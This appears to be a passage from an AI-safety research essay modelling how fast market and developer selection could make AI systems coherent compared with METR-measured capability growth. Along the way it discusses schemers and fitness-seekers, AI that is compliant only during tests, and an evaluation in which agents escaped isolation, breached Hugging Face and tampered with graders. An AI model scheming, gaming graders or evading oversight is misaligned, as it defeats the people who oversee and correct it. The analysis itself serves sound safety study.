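In a trial release, the seller can test versions faster than its customers can because it handles more orders. The factory's test required 880 orders per version, which took about four months to place. A seller that handles 100,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them to each version reaches that number within a day, though it still has to wait to compare December with March. A redesign does not have to spread, because an engineer can change the negotiator's instructions in every copy at once. At the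 market level, all four steps count as transmission change.

Frontier developers rarely publish how many updates, checkpoints and trial versions they make before each release, so the ratio of selection rounds to releases is uncertain. But even at one update an hour, a month of training would include about 700 rounds, while Google, at its fastest recent pace, released about two models a month.

### The behavioral selection model

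Fast selection matters for coherence only if it favours coherent patterns. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has published a way of thinking about this called the behavioral selection model. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, some part of the computation inside an AI that influences what the AI does. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead to its being reinforced, or to the deployment of the model that contains it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that do well under such selection:

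- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that comes just before selection in the causal chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that lies beyond deployment, such as long-term power, and seek selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims and habits that together earn a high score.

A purchasing model might place a good order because it wants the grader's approval, because it wants to be put in charge of the factory's money, or because it has picked up many useful habits about bolts and suppliers. The best version of each behaves almost identically in training, so R₁ − R₂ and s are both about zero. A schemer has a lasting, unified goal and a kludge may have none, but even very intense selection on behaviour would leave their proportions roughly unchanged. They would behave differently only after deployment, in situations that training did not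 contain.

Something other than the score must then decide between them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests breadth as one candidate. A single goal that applies everywhere may be reinforced in more situations than a habit that helps in one, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer also has to work out that scoring well now serves its long-term goal, and if that extra step never changes what the model does in training, it may fade. Any pressure towards a single goal would then produce one that is broad but short-term. This is a conjecture about training, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

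*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the point about breadth with a toy model. On each kind of task, an AI either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Each approach has its own average reward and improves at its own speed, and part of the improvement carries over to other tasks. If reasoning about reward carries over well and task-specific skills hardly do, reasoning about reward wins out once training includes enough different tasks, with more variety needed the rarer it is at the start.

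The result depends heavily on the assumption about what carries over. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which is not a goal, probably generalises well too. Broad training could therefore favour broad skills and leave the AI's aims as mixed as before. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes measuring these quantities in real language models.

The way a developer divides up the reward also affects how far a goal reaches. Training reinforces an action at time t according to its return,

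G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When rewards arrive at several points in a job, Redwood Research argues, training can favour patterns that serve one action's return at the expense of the whole job. A single model could in this way learn to undercut its own earlier steps. The opposite can happen in a composite, because several agents' work can determine one shared reward. A seller that scores the planner, the negotiator and the checker on the total cost of each order selects for cooperation among them. If it scores the checker separately on the faults it finds, the conflict stays. Customers need not have asked for either.

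The behavioral selection model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own aims, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Such reflection is close to Omohundro's self-reform, and could make a system more coherent without any selection by developers or customers. The model also leaves out culture, meaning aims that AIs might pick up from one another after deployment. The post expects culture to matter once AIs are stable enough, but notes that current ones tend to become unstable in very long contexts.

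### Redesign before failure

A developer that expects incoherent products to fail can redesign its own before any of them do. Suppose a seller earns $100 million a year from a composite system whose parts conflict, and believes that its revenue grows 5 percentage points more slowly each quarter than a coherent version's would. After a year, its revenue would be about 18% lower than the coherent version's, a loss of roughly $18 million a year. A $2 million redesign would be worth the cost, even though market selection of that strength would take decades to displace the incoherent version.

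If every seller reasoned this way, the whole market could change within one release cycle without any product losing share. Market data alone are therefore not enough to predict how long composites will last.

The seller does have to know that coherence is slowing its growth, and a 5% effect is hard to detect among differences in price, brand and luck. A seller that guesses wrong will rebuild its product just as quickly in the wrong direction. Lo and Zhao model this danger in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Their agents generate n variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. More variants always speed up adaptation. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds about as much speed as going from 1 to 10. On hard problems, the gain levels off.

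If a developer's test rewards the wrong behaviour, testing more variants only produces that behaviour sooner, while the measured scores keep improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. A market with weak selection would be a poor safeguard against a developer that rapidly selects its models using the wrong score.

Developers seem mostly to measure whether an AI completes its task. In its first two orders, the purchasing service paid $300 to gain two days on Monday and accepted a two-day delay to save $100 on Tuesday. A grader that checks only whether each part arrived before its deadline and within budget could pass both orders, and training would then not correct the contradiction. A grader that adds $100 to the cost for each day of delay would mark each order down by $100. This would push the service towards a single price for time, even though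 the grader doesn't compare the two orders.

Training with the second grader makes the model coherent on this one trade-off but doesn't give it a unified goal. It works only if the developer has decided how much weight to give delay, which the factory's own departments may dispute.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) connects the problem to older work on organisations. Steven Kerr described in 1975 how employers reward one behaviour while hoping for another, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives for a measurable activity draw effort away from other activities. In the paper's model, each copy of an agent either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards the same one of these actions for every copy, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

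If doing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 80% of copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. Any single copy would be rewarded more often by always doing the task (80% of the time instead of 68%), but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time only following the rule is rewarded. If a developer moves both lineages into a sandbox that rewards only the task, selection strongly favours the task-only lineage, even though it could not survive outside. Its s is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 per generation, so it grows from 10% to 90% of the population in about 20 generations.

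The mixed lineage fits poorly with the claim that selection produces coherence, because copies of one model behave differently in the same situation and the group does better as a result. But the exact mix depends on the harsh assumptions that all the copies face the same conditions and that those that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A developer can restore a withdrawn model from its saved weights.

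Task scores can miss large-scale coordination between agents, as an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows. According to Brennan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated environment, a set-up meant to keep them apart. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Nobody has established how the agents came to behave this way.

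Measuring the unwanted behaviour directly can also backfire. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao find that penalties produce real compliance only when they are moderate. Weak penalties leave the behaviour advantageous, and when evaluation is imperfect, very strong ones make looking compliant or evading control more advantageous. A developer that tested hard for consistency might likewise get systems that are consistent only during tests.

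Developers who anticipate what the market will favor can thus redesign their systems quickly instead of waiting for slow market selection, but only for traits they score. These traits probably include reliability on long tasks and some kinds of coherence. They are much less likely to include a unified goal, which doesn't raise a system's score if a collection of habits does the job equally well.

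### Breeders and wild populations

If developers do most of the selecting, "natural selection" may not be the right description. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known case for using the term. Natural selection requires variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions, including resemblance, since even a model trained from scratch reuses the architecture and data of earlier ones. He expects selection to favor selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better.

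This argument implies that s is positive, but not that it is large. If the extra options improve results by 10% in 1% of jobs, the average advantage is 0.1%. If that produced an equal advantage in quarterly growth, s would be about 0.001 per quarter, and the less scrupulous systems would need around 1,100 years to go from a 10% share to a 90% share.

Hendrycks would reply that selection depends on the number of generations rather than calendar time, because several AI generations could fit into a few minutes. With one-minute generations, the same shift takes three days. But a generation counts as a round of selection only if something has judged its results. Copying a purchasing agent takes a minute, while finding out that it signed a bad supply contract takes months. Short generations therefore speed up selection mainly where feedback is equally quick, as it is in training. Selfishness also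 doesn't imply a unified goal. One of Hendrycks' examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no plan but makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI meets the three conditions but argue that dogs meet them too. Humans control the reproduction of domesticated animals, and breeders have used that control to make many dogs meek and obedient. Developers have similar control over AI, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow from one another's lineages, which reduces the role of blind selection. Market competition need not favour dangerous traits either. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer.

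Domestication can be a very strong form of selection. A breeder who never lets an aggressive dog reproduce puts aggression at an enormous disadvantage in a single generation. On this view, selection on AI could be both strong and fast, but developers, like breeders, choose its direction. They will get the kind of system they prefer, whether that is a coherent one or a composite with a veto.

One worry is that a system could hide its aims from developers. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so its selfishness would have had to build up over many generations without developers noticing, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Under the behavioral selection model, however, a schemer could arise within one training run, and selection would not favor a kludge over it. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, but they would not call it Darwinian.

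Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they write, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One such system is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In an ecosystem, the test is whether a copy finds the computing power to survive, so feedback can be almost as fast as copying, which makes the one-minute generations more plausible.

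*Evolvable AI* argues that current techniques are edging in that direction. Boudry disagreed, first in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and then in a July commentary in *PNAS*, which had also published *Evolvable AI*. The longer version of the commentary, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, examines one of the paper's examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code. An agent's chance of leaving descendants depends largely on its scores in two coding tests. Humans chose those tests, so they still control selection, although the machine makes it faster.

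Müller and colleagues had also objected that AI has many selectors. A company may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement and attackers select for the ability to do harm. Boudry compares this to dog breeding, in which thousands of people with no common programme produced many kinds of dog. Varied selectors make it less likely that all AIs converge on one type.

The same reasoning applies to coherence. Log advantages at successive stages add up, so if a developer's tests give consistent systems an advantage of 0.20 and users' taste for persuasive ones reduces that by 0.15, the net s is only 0.05. Different users would produce different totals, and several designs could persist. Boudry's point seems right for systems that people choose, but it would not hold for AIs that copy themselves, because they all need computing power and have to avoid deletion.

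Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports them, since a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. They add that in experiments, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could make an ecosystem possible. They don't estimate how soon that might happen. Because AI development is secretive, they want any speculation about timescales to be made with "restrained confidence", and they argue for regulation as a precaution.

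In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders always judged by appearances, since for millennia they knew nothing of genetics. That is a fair reply for traits that appear often, such as aggression in dogs. It is weaker for traits that may stay hidden until circumstances change, and the behavioral selection model implies that a unified long-term goal is one of these. Boudry's stronger argument comes from Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems struggling to survive. A composite system may use dozens of models for a single job and then stop running them, so selection can improve every model without giving the whole system a lasting aim.

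Neither side attaches a number to the speed of selection, and the dispute over how close an ecosystem is will be hard to settle without any. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria. They would check a deployed system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
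- Something varies them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, benchmarks, market performance or the need to evade control favour some variants over others.
- It has access to outside resources such as browsers, cloud computing or robots.

A purchasing service that rewrites its own prompts would have at least two of these, and would gain a third if it could also start new copies of itself. Rana and Singh would make a system's release conditional on fixed limits, such as not acquiring cloud computing on its own and not deploying itself without supervision. These limits would keep reproduction under human control and so preserve the slower feedback of human decisions.

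They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tool libraries, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Combined with a count of running copies, these records would show which lineages grew and what each version inherited. Estimating s for coherence would also require recording a coherence score for every version.

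## Whether selection acts before composites become dangerous

Until developers keep such records, nobody can measure s for coherence directly. But one can work out how large s would have to be for coherent systems to spread before composites become dangerous. This means comparing two durations. With steady growth, coherent systems go from 10% of the market to 90% in

T = 4.39 / s

quarters. AI reaches a dangerous capability level after

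D = d × log₂(H* / H),

where H is the ability of today's systems, H* is the dangerous level on the same scale, and d is the time ability takes to double. Coherence spreads first only if T is shorter than D, so s must be greater than 4.39 / D, with D in quarters.

### From 16-hour to 167-hour tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure of ability that fits this formula. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has over a hundred software tasks and times skilled professionals on most of them. An AI agent tries each task six times. A curve fitted to the results gives the agent's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much sooner.

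Suppose today's best composites have a 16-hour horizon and become dangerous at 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon would have to double 3.4 times, which would take 13.5 months, or 4.5 quarters, at four months per doubling. To go from 10% to 90% of the market in that time, coherent systems would need an s of 4.39 / 4.5, or about 0.98 per quarter. The ratio of their market share to their rivals' would have to grow about 2.7-fold every quarter. A factory that takes four months to test a new model could test three in those 13.5 months.

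The 167-hour level is only an example. An agent that could do a month of an expert hacker's work might break into a well-defended company, but nobody has shown that danger begins at that point.

METR has published several doubling times that could replace the four-month figure. Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models since 2023, METR (2026) calculated 165 days with its older tasks and 131 days with a larger set. The last row of the table shows what would happen if that newest rate doubled.

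| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | s needed per quarter | Growth relative to rivals, per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 21.8 months | 0.60 | 1.8 times |
| 165 days | 18.4 months | 0.72 | 2.0 times |
| 131 days | 14.5 months | 0.91 | 2.5 times |
| 65 days | 7.3 months | 1.81 | 6.1 times |

The starting point of 16 hours is probably out of date. When METR added its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best horizon was 16 hours in May and has doubled every 131 days since, it had reached about 49 hours by early December, which leaves under eight months and raises the necessary s to 1.7. If it has doubled every 65 days, it had reached 150 hours by then, which leaves only ten days.

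These dates apply to tidy software tasks with clear success criteria. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable tasks. Dangerous ability outside software, such as in running a laboratory, could therefore arrive much later than dangerous hacking ability.

### Evidence that growth has sped up

The 65-day row would be far-fetched at the old pace of capability improvement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

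METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

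Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

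If time horizons sped up by the same factors, starting from the 131-day rate, the factor of 1.4 would give an s of about 1.3, and the full range would give values from 1.0 to 2.6. This comparison is loose because the index and the time horizon measure different things over different periods. But even the lowest value requires coherent systems to grow 2.7 times as fast as their rivals.

Staff estimates are harder to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. If that were true of the whole company, progress should have much more than doubled. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating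 AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Acceleration may also end. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as more data came in and isn't confident in its current view.

AI performance on paid work has improved at a similar pace. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A product whose market share rose from 2.5% to 41.3% over the same period would have an s of about 0.8 per quarter. The index doesn't measure danger,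 and the 41.3% score comes from Anthropic's test of its own model. Still, the scores suggest that over the past year the ability to complete whole projects grew about as fast as coherent systems would need to spread.

### Which input matters most

No evidence from AI markets shows coherent systems spreading that fast. Revenue growth gives another estimate of s. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. That gives Anthropic an s of about 0.26 per quarter relative to OpenAI, enough to go from 10% to 90% of their combined revenue in a little over four years. Few firms of any kind have gained on a large rival so quickly, and the coherence of Anthropic's models may have contributed little to that growth.

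The next table uses that figure and two earlier ones: an s of 0.05, the illustrative value for a 5% advantage in results, and an s of about 0.7, the value for agents gaining on human-driven use at OpenRouter. Each cell gives the share of coherent systems when AI reaches the 167-hour level, if their share starts at 10%.

| s per quarter | Level reached in 21.8 months | In 14.5 months | In 7.3 months |
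|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| 0.26 | 42% | 28% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 77% | 38% |

With a 5% advantage, coherent systems are still rare in every case when the dangerous level arrives. With an s of 0.7, they hold most of the market by then only if it arrives late enough.

The value of s is also far more uncertain than the other inputs. The doubling times differ by a factor of three. Raising the dangerous level tenfold, to ten months of work, adds 3.3 doublings and so only doubles the time available. Starting at 1% of the market instead of 10% makes selection take about 50% longer. But the values of s from financial models and AI markets range from about 0.03 to 0.7, which changes how long selection takes by a factor of more than 20.

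Weak selection would still be too slow even if the danger threshold were much higher. Suppose composites became dangerous only when they could do ten years of full-time work, or 20,000 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that level is 3.7 years away, and coherent systems would still need an s of 0.30. With an s of 0.05, they would have about 19% of the market by then.

The distance to the threshold is decisive only if AI has already crossed it. No time is then left for selection to act, so no value of s is large enough.

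### Thresholds that AI may already have passed

Whether AI has crossed a dangerous level depends on the kind of harm, and for cyberattacks by people there are signs that it has at least begun to. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

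That last point counts against saying that AI has passed a threshold of severe harm. However, the attackers' set-up, a tool that scans for weaknesses and a cheap model that writes the exploits, is a simple composite. It doesn't need consistent preferences from one victim to the next, because each attack is a separate job and most of them can fail. Where harm comes from many short attempts, composites could therefore become dangerous well before any agent can finish a month-long task.

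Developers set their own thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, but doubted that the company's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. By Anthropic's standard, then, the best models have already reached one dangerous level but not the more dangerous one. Treating a model as over a threshold is partly a precaution, so it doesn't prove that the model would help a novice build a weapon.

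Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Crossing this threshold does not necessarily harm anyone directly, but it shortens d for every other threshold.

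AI systems have also acted against their operators' intentions, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had designed those agents as one system with one goal, so the incident, though well short of a catastrophe, suggests that a loose collection of agents can already do real damage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most direct estimate of the time left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents might build persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

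For coherent systems to go from 10% to 90% of the market in twelve months, the ratio of their market share to their rivals' would have to triple every quarter. To do it in six months, the ratio would have to grow ninefold every quarter. Amodei's forecast is one person's judgment, and he is arguing for a slowdown. But the forecast would have to be wrong by years for ordinary market selection to be fast enough.

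### Models that customers never use

All these calculations assume that the dangerous systems compete for customers, but the most capable ones may not. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* described a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Business Today's summary of the story, *'Stop training new models'*, describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones.

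Anthropic already relies on such models for its research. METR's report covers three that finished training between July and October 2026, and they account for part of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.) Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The post also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

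Selection has less time to act when developers' internal systems are ahead of the ones they sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, about four months, which is one doubling in the illustrative case. If the best systems on the market have a 16-hour horizon and their developers' internal systems are one doubling ahead, the internal systems reach 167 hours after 9.5 months instead of 13.5. Coherent products would then need an s of about 1.4, meaning they would have to grow four times as fast as their rivals each quarter. Growth among products cannot directly change a system that its developer never releases.

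Customers still have some indirect influence. Their payments help fund the next training run, and an internal model may share data, recipes or a harness with products on sale. A developer might also release a model to a few companies. Business Today mentions a proposal to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. With so few buyers, selection would depend heavily on chance, as it does with few sellers.

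Inside the company, researchers decide which models to use and how to arrange them, and they may well choose composites, as OpenAI did when it ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Such research rewards checkable results, and it gives thousands of agents a great deal of computing power long before any customer could buy the same arrangement. Keeping such a system inside the company wouldn't contain all the risk, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same general point to Axios.

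### What delays change

Slowing capability growth would give selection more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, and that Amodei wants a law setting this wait at 60 to 90 days.

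Modellers expect the first of these steps to achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Delaying one company's large training run does not stop its smaller experiments or its rivals' work.

Waiting periods do somewhat better. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, test them in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Multiplying the wait by the number of model generations would give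 a longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, in which case 14-day waits would total 84 days.

The next table adds each delay to the 13.5 months of the illustrative case. It uses the modelled delays to superintelligence, which may not apply to a 167-hour horizon. The last two rows use the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might gain.

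| Measure | Added time | s needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic's training delay | 2 to 3 days | 0.97 |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 0.90 |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 0.75 |
| One extra year | 12 months | 0.52 |
| Two extra years | 24 months | 0.35 |

Even with two extra years, coherent systems would need a stronger advantage than Anthropic's revenue growth gave it over OpenAI. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A slowdown that long could give market selection enough time to act. With an s of 0.26, coherent systems would need 4.2 years in total, about three more than the illustrative case allows.

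Some delays don't help selection, or even hinder it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on how companies develop AI, such as caps on computing power, from longer safety tests before release. Longer tests keep new designs from customers while the systems inside the company continue to improve, so T grows and D stays the same. The same happens if a developer holds back a coherent product. Selection gains time only when capability growth slows and customers can still choose among products as quickly as before.

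Delays in the US could also slow developers elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models and methods to learn from. Composites that criminals build on Chinese open models would therefore reach a given level later than the leading American systems do. In the illustrative case, an extra six and a half months lowers the necessary s from 0.98 to 0.66, a bigger change than a 60-day wait produces in the model.

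It is also hard to tell how much any company has slowed. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or can see when it starts, and that the company decides for itself which research the 14-day rule covers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay.

### The order of events

Coherent systems could take over the market before composites become dangerous if customers strongly preferred them and that danger were still years away. There is some evidence for each condition. AI markets have moved with an s of 0.5 to 0.7 for several quarters, and longer tasks make reliability more valuable. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, and Anthropic has not found that its models cross the threshold for novel weapons. But those market shifts favoured agents over chat and the labs' own coding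 tools over their rivals'. No market data show customers leaving composites for coherent systems nearly as fast, and in the experiments on paid work, the better design depended on the job.

The evidence is stronger that composites will become dangerous before selection acts. For selection to act first, s would have to be about 0.6 even at METR's slowest doubling time, and well above 1 at the pace its latest assessment suggests. A plausible advantage for coherence at work is closer to 0.05 and may reverse when demand changes. Some harmful uses of composites have already begun, and the most capable systems may never be offered to customers. If selection by customers were the only process, the first dangerous systems would very probably come from the present mix, and composites would still be common among them.

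Redesign could make AI systems coherent at about the same time as it makes them dangerous. Anthropic finished training three internal models in roughly four months. At that rate, a developer could finish about ten in the 13.5 months of the illustrative case. If developers wanted coherence and each new model closed a fifth of the remaining gap, ten models would close nearly 90% of the original gap, even if no customers changed supplier. However, developers do not seem to aim for consistency across tasks, and Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer.

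The capability measure already includes consistency within a task. METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. An agent that undoes its own repairs will fail such a task. So if danger begins when AI can finish a month-long job, the systems that reach that point will already coordinate their work well over a month, though their goals could still differ from one job to the next. This applies both to a single agent and to a group made up of a planner, several workers and a checker.
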